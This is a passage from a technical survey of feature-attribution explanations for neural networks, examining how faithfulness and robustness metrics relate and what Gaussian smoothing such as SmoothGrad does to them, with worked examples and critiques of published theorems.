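# Robustness and faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations of neural networks

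## Attribution maps and the two properties asked of them

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a trained machine-learning model, that describe how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. For tabular data, the features are columns, and the scores fit in a small bar chart. Researchers compute attributions because a person can learn very little directly from a neural network's parameters. There may be millions of them, and no single one corresponds to a particular pixel or column.

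Attribution of this kind is post hoc, meaning that it explains an already trained model without altering it. It is also local, since it explains one prediction and not the model's behaviour as a whole. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes, while gradient methods send a signal back through the network from the output to the input.

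Users want attribution scores to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model's output depends on the input, and robust, meaning that they stay much the same when the input changes a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give an example of how badly robustness can fail. A ResNet, a common type of image network, labelled a 224 by 224 pixel photograph a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. They searched for the small change to the photograph that would most disturb its gradient heatmap, and found one that a person can hardly see. The label stayed the same and the probability moved to 0.7307, but the two heatmaps looked remarkably different.

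In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use tabular data. One of their neural networks classifies defendants in US state courts as bail or no bail from their criminal records and demographic data (the COMPAS dataset, 18,876 people). An attribution for one defendant gives each column a score, so a reader could see, for instance, whether past offences affected the output more than age did. A small change of the input is harder to define here, because the COMPAS columns are categories and can't be changed by adding a little noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compared each defendant only with similar defendants in a test set of roughly 600.

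### How the methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's scalar output for one class, where the input $x$ has features $x_1,\dots,x_d$. The attribution is a vector $\phi(x)$. Most of the evidence on faithfulness and robustness concerns seven methods, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes in a common notation.

- The gradient, $\phi(x)=\nabla f(x)$, consists of the partial derivatives: how fast the output rises as one feature rises and the others stay put. In a linear model these are simply the weights. The gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. For $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ the output climbs from 0 to 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, yet the derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034.
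- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:
  $$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$
  The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which repairs the levelling-off problem.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input: $\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothing width. In practice this is a mean over $n$ copies, as in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Some versions average absolute values instead, which gives a different quantity because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel.
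- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It queries the model on many copies of the input with some features switched off, then fits a simple model $g$ to the answers by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(x_z)-g(z))^2+\Omega(g)$. Here $z$ lists which features are on, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.
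- SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is the average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ over all orders in which the features could arrive. Exact computation takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, so most software samples.
- Occlusion covers a patch $p$ with a neutral value and records the drop in output, $\phi_p(x)=f(x)-f(x \text{ without } p)$.
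- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of coarse maps $A^k$. It weights each map by $\alpha_k$, the average over positions of the gradient of $f$ with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is a blurry heatmap that software enlarges to the size of the image.

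These methods can give different attributions for the same prediction without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, but $(0,1)$ with the baseline $(1,0)$, because only $x_2$ changes between that baseline and $(1,1)$. Each vector correctly divides up the change in $f$ from its own baseline. The gradient at the same point is $(1,1)$, and so is occlusion with zero as the neutral value. A claim that one of these vectors is faithful therefore needs to specify which change in the input the vector is supposed to account for.

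### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A heatmap that covers the dog in a photo and leaves out the lawn is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used the dog. To show the harm in confusing the two properties, the paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

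An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, because the highlights look more sensible on the good ones, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

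### Scores for faithfulness

The most general such measure in this literature is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*. Choose a random perturbation $I$ to subtract from the input. The attribution yields a forecast of the resulting drop in output, namely the scores multiplied by the perturbation and summed. Infidelity is the mean squared error of this forecast:

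$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

An attribution scores well on infidelity if it predicts the effect of the chosen perturbations, so the best attribution depends on that choice. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient is best in the limit where $I$ is a tiny step in one feature. If $I$ instead sets features to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input is occlusion when single features are removed, and the Shapley value when random groups are removed with suitable probabilities. Infidelity is therefore a family of scores, and many methods are optimal for at least one of them.

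Gradient distance fixes the target in advance:

$$\|\phi(x)-\nabla f(x)\|.$$

This measure depends only on how close an attribution is to the model's gradient, so the gradient itself scores zero, the best possible score. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) square the measure, integrate it over the whole input domain and call the result gradient matching.

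Removal scores go by the order of the features. Take out the $k$ features with the highest scores, replace them with neutral values, and write $x_{\setminus k}$ for what is left. One common version, comprehensiveness, is the drop

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k}),$$

and a large drop is good. The deletion curve plots $f(x_{\setminus k})$ as $k$ grows, where a small area under the curve is good, and the insertion curve runs the other way, adding features to an empty or blurred input. All of these reward putting the features that matter most to the output at the top of the ranking. Doubling every score changes nothing. Nor can a removal score separate the loss of important features from the model's reaction to an odd-looking picture with holes in it.

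### Scores for robustness

The oldest of the robustness scores here is the local Lipschitz constant of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the largest ratio between the change of the attribution and the change of the input within a small neighbourhood:

$$\max_{0<\|y-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The measure rewards attributions that change slowly in every direction. The maximum rate of change is hard to find because many attribution methods have no derivative to follow. The two authors therefore used an optimiser to try 200 nearby inputs per example (40 for the slower LIME and SHAP) and kept the largest rate of change found. Their reported values may therefore underestimate the true maximum.

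Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, drops the division:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is low when attributions change little anywhere within the radius $r$. It can't exceed $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant over the same ball. The difference between the two measures matters for the many networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. The gradient of such a network jumps at certain boundaries, and a jump over a vanishing distance makes the Lipschitz constant infinite, whereas max-sensitivity reflects only the size of the jump.

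Both scores implicitly assume that the model does the same thing at $x$ and at $y$. Agarwal and colleagues object that it may not. They trained a small network to separate two classes arranged in circles and then nudged some of the inputs. The predicted class stayed the same, but some nudged inputs had hidden-layer representations close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation *should* change when the model's behaviour does, and propose, among others, relative output stability:

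$$\max_{y}\;\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(y)\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(y)\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

The maximum is taken over nearby $y$ with the same predicted class as $x$, and $h$ is the model's output before it is converted to a class label. The division by $\phi(x)$ is entry by entry, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, despite the score's name. The score is low when the attribution changes in proportion to the output, and high when the attribution changes but the output does not.

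Researchers disagree somewhat about whether robustness is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes a model reasons similarly whenever similar inputs lead to similar outputs. On that assumption, a method that explains two such cases differently is unfaithful by definition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola are less sure. They imagine a classifier that uses both the object and background noise, with the relevant noise varying from image to image, and ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. They think it probably should if the goal is to debug the model. For someone who wants to understand both the model and the object, they would have the explanation ignore the noise, in which case it may need to be more robust than the model.

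### Where the two properties agree and where they collide

An attribution method that returns the same vector of nonzero scores for every input is perfectly robust for every model. Its local Lipschitz constant, max-sensitivity and relative output stability are all zero. Yeh and colleagues note that this constant attribution is optimal under their sensitivity measure, but it is worthless because nobody can learn anything about a prediction from scores that are the same for every input. A robustness score alone is therefore not evidence that an attribution is good.

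For a linear model, however, a constant attribution can be exactly right. If $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so setting $\phi(x)=w$ makes both gradient distance and max-sensitivity zero. Infidelity is also zero for every choice of perturbation $I$, because $f(x)-f(x-I)=w^\top I$. Tadesse and colleagues add two more properties, similar scores for similar features and low complexity, and observe that an explanation can be the best possible on all four only if the model's gradient is constant.

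(Even the linear case has a catch. Integrated Gradients returns $w_i(x_i-x_i')$ there, which changes with the input because each feature's contribution does. It loses points for robustness while describing the model perfectly. Yeh and colleagues accordingly compare attributions that include multiplication by the input separately from those that don't.)

The simplest case where the two properties really conflict is the earlier product, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Its gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$. Shifting the input by $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ shifts the gradient by $(\delta_2,\delta_1)$, which has the same length. So an input shift of length 0.1 moves the gradient by exactly 0.1, whatever the direction or starting point.

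Suppose someone wants a steadier attribution $\phi$, one that moves by only $s<0.1$ between two inputs $x$ and $y$ that lie 0.1 apart. The triangle inequality gives

$$0.1=\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla f(x)-\phi(x)\|+s+\|\phi(y)-\nabla f(y)\|.$$

The gradient distances at $x$ and $y$ must add up to at least $0.1-s$, so at one of the two inputs $\phi$ is off by at least half of that. For a constant attribution this means 0.05, which is not much. But the cost grows with the region. Apply the same argument to opposite points on the edge of a disc of radius $R$. If $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1 throughout the disc, its gradient distance reaches at least $(1-L)R$ somewhere on the edge. An attribution that changes half as fast as the gradient is off by half the radius. (SmoothGrad, incidentally, doesn't enter into this bargain here: the noise in $(x_2+\varepsilon_2,\,x_1+\varepsilon_1)$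 averages to zero, and what comes out is the gradient again, no steadier than before.)

This conflict depends on using gradient distance to measure faithfulness. An alternative measure is infidelity, here with the single perturbation $I=x$, which sets both features to zero at once. The attribution $(x_2/2,\,x_1/2)$, which is the averaged gradient inside Integrated Gradients before multiplication by the input, predicts a drop of $x_1x_2/2+x_1x_2/2=x_1x_2$. This equals the true drop, so its infidelity is zero at every input. It also moves by only 0.05 when the input shifts by 0.1. The plain gradient predicts $2x_1x_2$, twice the true drop. By this measure, the steadier attribution is also the more faithful one.

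The choice of robustness score also matters. When the input moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.07,\,0.93)$, a shift of about 0.1, the output falls only from 1 to 0.995 because the rise in one feature offsets the fall in the other. The gradient moves by its usual 0.1, so the ratio inside relative output stability is about 20, a poor result. When the input moves to $(1.07,\,1.07)$ instead, the gradient moves just as far, but the ratio is about 0.7. Under the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the gradient would be unfaithful for the first pair of inputs, even though it is the exact derivative at both.

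Unsurprisingly, then, published conclusions differ. Tadesse and colleagues, who rely chiefly on gradient distance, treat faithfulness and robustness as being in tension. Yeh and colleagues, who use infidelity, conclude that there need not be a trade-off. For the networks people actually explain, which are much more complex than $x_1x_2$, we need evidence to determine whether robustness reduces faithfulness, by how much, and under which definition.

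## Proofs about what smoothing does to an attribution

The averaging that turns the gradient into SmoothGrad can be applied to any attribution method. The smoothing width σ sets the amount of smoothing, so one can study exactly how robustness and faithfulness change as σ grows. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can lower infidelity and max-sensitivity together, while Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, report a proof that SmoothGrad increases robustness but reduces faithfulness. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict, because their measures of faithfulness compare the attribution with different targets.

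### What averaging guarantees about robustness

Write $\phi_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x+\varepsilon)]$ for the smoothed attribution and $S(\phi,x)$ for the max-sensitivity at $x$ with some fixed radius $r$. The first theorem of Yeh and colleagues, for Gaussian noise, is

$$S(\phi_\sigma,x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(\phi,x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The smoothed attribution at $x$ is no more sensitive than the original attribution is on average around $x$. This is because adding the same noise $\varepsilon$ to $x$ and to an input $y$ within $r$ of it keeps the two within $r$ of each other, so the original attribution changes between the noisy copies by at most $S(\phi,x+\varepsilon)$. The change in the smoothed attribution is the average of these changes over the noise, and changes in different directions partly cancel. By the same argument, if the original attribution has Lipschitz constant $L$ everywhere,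 the smoothed one has a constant of at most $L$.

However, the average on the right can exceed the sensitivity at $x$ itself. For example, the gradient of a single ReLU unit, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Let $r=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$. At $x=0.05$ the jump lies within the radius, and smoothing cuts the max-sensitivity from 1 to 0.20. At $x=0.2$ the jump lies outside the radius, so the raw gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0. Smoothing raises it to 0.15, because some of the noisy copies land on the other side of the jump. In a ReLU network, smoothing spreads each jump over a neighbourhood, which greatly reduces the max-sensitivity right next to the jump but increases it a little further away.

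*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, a 2020 paper, bounds the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad regardless of how sensitive the original attribution is. If the model's output $f$ satisfies $|f|<F$ everywhere, the constant is at most $2F/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smoothing width. The proof writes the second derivatives of the smoothed model as averages of $f$ multiplied by a polynomial in the noise, so it only requires $f$ to be bounded, and the gradient can have jumps. For a class probability, which never exceeds 1, a smoothing width of 0.5 gives a constant of at most 8.

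Part of this gain comes from the scores getting smaller. A similar argument shows that the SmoothGrad vector is never longer than about $0.8F/\sigma$, so for a bounded model all the scores go to zero as σ grows. Halving every score halves the max-sensitivity without changing which pixels stand out on the heatmap.

These theorems concern the exact average, which is not computed in practice. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) separates SmoothGrad into mollification, which smooths a rough function by averaging it, and Monte Carlo integration, which estimates that average from random samples. The sampling adds some instability. For the ReLU unit at $x=0$ with $\sigma=0.2$, each noisy gradient is 0 or 1 with equal chance. With 50 noisy copies, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.1, which is five times as much as the exact average changes when the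 input shifts by 0.01. Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every input fixes this. The inequality above then also holds for the finite average, because the argument applies to each noisy copy separately.

### How smoothing can lower infidelity

The second theorem of Yeh and colleagues is the more surprising one. Let $D_x=f(x)-f(x-I)$ be the true drop in output at $x$ under the perturbation $I$, and let $z=x+\varepsilon$ be a noisy copy. The scores at $z$ give a forecast $I^\top\phi(z)$, and one can ask how well this forecast does for the drop at $x$. The theorem uses two ratios, both with the mean squared error of that forecast underneath:

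$$C_1=\max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(D_z-D_x)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\phi(z)-D_x)^2\big]},\qquad
C_2=\max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z[I^\top\phi(z)-D_x])^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\phi(z)-D_x)^2\big]}.$$

$C_2$ measures how far the forecast errors cancel when one averages over the noisy copies. It never exceeds 1, and it is small if some copies forecast too much and others too little. $C_1$ compares the variation of the true drop among the copies with the forecast error. It is small when the model responds to $I$ in much the same way everywhere nearby while the attribution jumps about. The theorem then bounds the infidelity of the smoothed attribution by

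$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_\sigma,x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,z)\big].$$

The factor comes from two bounds involving the mean squared forecast error. By the definition of $C_2$, the infidelity of the smoothed attribution is at most $C_2$ times this error. The forecast error compares scores from $z$ with the drop at $x$, whereas the infidelity at $z$ compares them with the drop at $z$. $C_1$ controls how much the error changes when $D_x$ is replaced by $D_z$, and expanding the square shows that the average infidelity around $x$ is at least $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$ times the mean squared forecast error. Combining these two bounds gives the theorem.

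Yeh and colleagues require $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, but this condition is too weak because the denominator is positive only for $C_1$ below $1/4$. At $C_1=0.5$ the bound would be negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error. Keeping the square of $D_z-D_x$ in the expansion fixes this by replacing $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$ with $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is positive for every $C_1$ below 1. The theorem then holds under the printed condition, with a smaller factor than before.

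A valid bound establishes an improvement only if the factor is at most 1. In the original version this means $C_2\le1-2\sqrt{C_1}$, so a $C_1$ of 0.04 requires a $C_2$ of at most 0.6. The comparison is also with the average infidelity in the neighbourhood, which Yeh and colleagues take to be usually very close to the infidelity at $x$. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) called the theorem sound but asked whether anyone can estimate $C_1$ and $C_2$ in practice. That seems the right question, since without these values the theorem shows only that smoothing *can* help. Yeh and colleagues found lower infidelity in their experiments with image classifiers, which supports the claim more directly than the bound does.

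A companion result in their appendix explains why one might expect smoothing to help. If an attribution changes much more than the model's output does around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

### Proofs that point the other way

Tan and Tian argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, whatever the model, and say they have proved this for SmoothGrad. Tadesse and colleagues observe that the faithfulness score behind this result reduces to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and Euclidean distance measures similarity. In that setting, half of the trade-off follows immediately, because the raw gradient has a gradient distance of zero and any smoothing that changes it makes it less faithful. The other half, that smoothing increases robustness, needs a proof.

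Tan and Tian report that composing a non-robust model with a kernel, as smoothing does, gives strictly more robust explanations. This can't hold for every model and every input if robustness is measured by max-sensitivity at a single input, because the ReLU unit at $x=0.2$ is a counterexample. The result therefore needs either a different measure or some condition on the model.

Tan and Tian also describe themselves as the first to introduce the trade-off, though the worry behind it is older. In 2019, Yeh and colleagues discussed the objection that lowering an explanation's sensitivity might reduce its fidelity and push it towards the useless constant explanation, and they offered their second theorem in reply.

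In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) prove a result that looks similar but is about training stability, meaning how much the attribution for a fixed input changes when the training set changes by one example. They state that this stability does not imply robustness to adversarial changes of the input. They measure faithfulness as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, which for SmoothGrad is gradient distance.

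For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, they first bound the instability of the raw gradient. The bound falls with the number of training examples and rises with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, they multiply it by

$$\Big(\frac{A}{\sigma}\Big)^{1/(\beta c+1)},$$

where $A$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, $\beta$ measures how fast the gradient of the training loss can change with the weights, and $c$ sets the learning rate, which is at most $c/t$ at step $t$. Ye and Farnia summarise this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it weaker than that. If $\beta c=1$, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29 per cent, and if $\beta c=9$, by only 7 per cent. At the other end, the factor grows without limit as σ goes to zero, even though SmoothGrad then turns into the raw gradient. So the theorem gives an improvement only once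 σ exceeds $A$.

Their second bound limits the gradient distance of SmoothGrad to $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input features and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weight matrices. This can't hold for ReLU networks, because it needs activation functions without kinks. Just to the right of $x=0$, the gradient of $\max(0,x)$ is 1 and SmoothGrad is about one half, however small $\sigma$ is, whereas the bound goes to zero with $\sigma$.

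Ye and Farnia conclude that smoothing trades fidelity for stability because one bound falls as σ grows and the other rises. Two upper bounds don't prove this, since an upper bound on an error can change while the error stays the same. For a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, plain SmoothGrad returns $w$ for every σ, so the gradient distance is always zero and smoothing has no effect on how far $w$ moves in retraining. The first bound still goes to zero as σ grows, but only because the theorem covers an adjusted SmoothGrad, which rescales the noisy inputs to keep their length below a fixed limit. This makes the model's output bounded, and the scores of a bounded model shrink as noise increases.

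Whether the true errors trade off depends on what retraining changes. Suppose that one trained model is $x+0.1\sin(10x)$ and that retraining shifts its ripple by a quarter of a cycle, to $x+0.1\sin(10x+\pi/2)$. At $x=0$ the raw gradients are 2 and 1. The two SmoothGrad scores differ by 0.61 with $\sigma=0.1$ and by only 0.01 with $\sigma=0.3$, but the first model's score moves further from its raw gradient as $\sigma$ grows, so the errors do trade off. If retraining instead changes the overall slope, to $1.5x+0.1\sin(10x)$, the scores differ by 0.5 at every $\sigma$, and smoothing does not reduce the instability. The evidence for a trade-off in trained networks comes from Ye and Farnia's measurements, in which the instability fell and the distance from the raw map rose as they increased $\sigma$.

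### The same calculation gives both conclusions

The theorem about infidelity and the claims about gradient distance fit together once the perturbations are Gaussian. Let $I$ have mean zero and standard deviation $s$ in every feature. The infidelity of a score vector $\phi$ is then a quadratic function of $\phi$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best vector,

$$\phi^*=\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]=\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2).$$

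The term with $f(x)$ drops out because $I$ averages to zero, and replacing $-I$ by $\varepsilon$ changes nothing because the Gaussian is symmetric. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts for the Gaussian distribution, turns the last expression into $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$. This is SmoothGrad with smoothing width $s$. Putting it back into the quadratic gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,x)=\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*,x)+s^2\,\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2.$$

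Infidelity with Gaussian perturbations of width $s$ therefore measures the distance to SmoothGrad of width $s$, apart from a term that no attribution can remove. Gradient distance measures the distance to SmoothGrad of width zero. The infidelity in excess of that term, divided by $s^2$, approaches the squared gradient distance as $s$ goes to zero. The two scores belong to one family, and the proofs reach different conclusions about smoothing because they use different members of it.

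*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the same lemma to connect SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a variant of LIME that perturbs the input with Gaussian noise. If both use the same noise, their expected scores are identical for every function and every input. When the noise is independent across features, a feature's score depends only on the covariance between that feature and the model's output. SmoothGrad is therefore also the slope of a regression line through the model's outputs, which is a good reason not to think of it as merely a degraded gradient.

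The function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(10x)$ illustrates the effect numerically. Its gradient, $1+\cos(10x)$, varies between 0 and 2. Smoothing multiplies the cosine by $e^{-50\sigma^2}$ and leaves the 1 unchanged. The table gives the score at $x=0$, the score's maximum rate of change over all $x$, and both measures of unfaithfulness at $x=0$, with perturbations of width $s=0.1$ for infidelity.

| Smoothing width σ | Score | Lipschitz constant | Gradient distance | Infidelity above its minimum |
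|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 6.07 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.0035 |

Smoothing with a width of 0.1 makes the attribution steadier and lowers its infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues claim is possible. It also increases the gradient distance, as Tan and Tian would expect. Increasing the width to 0.3 makes the attribution almost constant and worsens both measures of faithfulness. With $s=0.3$ instead, the infidelity in the last column would be lowest for $\sigma=0.3$ and highest for the raw gradient.

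The smoothed score predicts changes in the output with a lower average squared error than the exact gradient, but it isn't more accurate for every input step. For a step of 0.1, the output rises by 0.184, and the gradient's prediction of 0.2 is closer than the smoothed score's 0.161. For a step of 0.2, the output rises by 0.291, and the smoothed score's prediction of 0.321 is much closer than the gradient's 0.4. The smoothed score does better overall because steps of this size are common enough under the noise and squaring gives large errors more weight. The gradient is still the better choice for infinitesimal steps.

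The second theorem of Yeh and colleagues can't establish the improvement in this example. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ lowers the infidelity at $x=0$ by 71 per cent, from 0.0022 to 0.0006, but the first ratio, $C_1$, is 1.16, too large for either version of the bound. Less smoothing lowers the ratio, but even at $\sigma=0.01$ the factor in the theorem is at least 1.35, so the bound still allows the infidelity to rise. The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Stein's lemma gives a sharper result for Gaussian perturbations, but it doesn't apply to perturbations that blank out square patches of an image, which Yeh and colleagues used in many of their experiments.

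The choice of $s$ depends on what the explanation is for. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassification needs a map close to the raw gradient, while someone using a network to discover a pattern in nature, such as which part of a retinal photograph relates to anaemia, needs a map that would stay similar if the network were retrained. Neither purpose determines a specific value of $s$, but deciding how large a change in the input one wants to understand does determine a width for the perturbations. SmoothGrad with that width is then the most faithful attribution by the infidelity measure, whether or not it is robust.

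### Smoothing as a filter

The sine example contains a single ripple. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use the Fourier transform to write a network as a sum of many waves of different frequencies. Let $\hat f(\omega)$ be the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$. Averaging over noisy inputs weakens fast waves more than slow ones, so they describe SmoothGrad and many related methods as low-pass filters. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies $\hat f(\omega)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2}$.

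In this view, a smoothed attribution is the exact gradient of a different model, the surrogate $\tilde f$. For SmoothGrad the surrogate is the average of $f$ over noisy inputs. The explanation gap is the difference between the two models' gradients, squared and added up over the training data $\mathcal X$:

$$\mathcal G=\int_{\mathcal X}\big\|\nabla(f-\tilde f)(x)\big\|^2\,dx.$$

This is gradient matching again, with the smoothed attribution as the explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues rewrite the gap as an integral over frequencies using Parseval's theorem, which equates the total squared size of a function with that of its Fourier transform. For Gaussian smoothing, one can work out this integral exactly, along with the other quantities in the sine example. The totals over the whole input space, up to a common constant, are as follows.

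- Squared gradient distance: $\displaystyle\int\|\omega\|^2\big(1-e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2}\big)^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|^2\,d\omega$.
- Infidelity above its minimum, for Gaussian perturbations of width $s$: $\displaystyle s^2\int\|\omega\|^2\big(e^{-s^2\|\omega\|^2/2}-e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2}\big)^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|^2\,d\omega$.
- Squared rate of change of the attribution: $\displaystyle\int\|\omega\|^4e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}\,|\hat f(\omega)|^2\,d\omega$.

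As σ grows, the gradient distance rises and the rate of change falls at every frequency. So SmoothGrad has a monotone trade-off between robustness and gradient distance, provided that the integrals are finite. The infidelity falls until σ reaches $s$ and then rises, so robustness trades off against fidelity only when σ is above $s$.

Two things limit what this implies for a trained network. The integrals are finite only if $f$ levels off suitably far from the origin. They also cover the entire input space, nearly all of which is images that nobody would show to a classifier. The behaviour around one real photograph can be the opposite, as with the ReLU unit at $x=0.2$.

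For many attribution methods nobody can write down the surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use a proxy. They compute the average spatial frequency of a heatmap, which is high for grainy maps and low for blurry ones, and take the difference between the value for the raw gradient and the value for the method in question. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the raw gradient has an average frequency of 0.390 in their units. SmoothGrad brings it down to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Grad-CAM has a gap of 0.097 and Integrated Gradients only 0.007. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gap of SmoothGrad is 0.017, and on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, it is 0.001. (The entry for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 gives a frequency of 1.133 next to a gap of 0.130, which do not match. A frequency of 0.133 would.)

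These numbers are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the name suggests. The proxy depends only on how grainy a heatmap is, not on where its bright areas are. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifting a heatmap doesn't change the result, but a heatmap shifted from the dog to the lawn would still have a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong pixels. An attribution can therefore have a small gap and be very unfaithful. For SmoothGrad, the proxy is unnecessary because one can subtract the two heatmaps directly, as Ye and Farnia do. Graininess also differs from robustness because it concerns neighbouring pixels in one heatmap rather than the heatmaps of neighbouring inputs.

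In the same experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained the network with a rounded version of the ReLU. This network's raw gradient had an average frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the original network, and a gap of zero by definition. SmoothGrad had almost nothing left to remove, and its gap was 0.005. The size of the trade-off depends on how much fast variation the model contains, in keeping with the formulas above. However, the rounded network is a different model, so its clean heatmaps do not explain the original one.

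### Functions that smoothing does not steady

Smoothing removes ripples, and a function can curve without rippling. For $f(x)=x^3$ the gradient is $3x^2$, and averaging it over Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[3(x+\varepsilon)^2\big]=3x^2+3\sigma^2.$$

The smoothed gradient is the raw gradient plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the smoothed gradients at two inputs, so the max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant are the same for every σ. The gradient distance is $3\sigma^2$, which grows with σ. By these measures, smoothing reduces faithfulness without improving robustness.

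The exponential function is worse. Its gradient is $e^x$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{x+\varepsilon}\big]=e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x.$$

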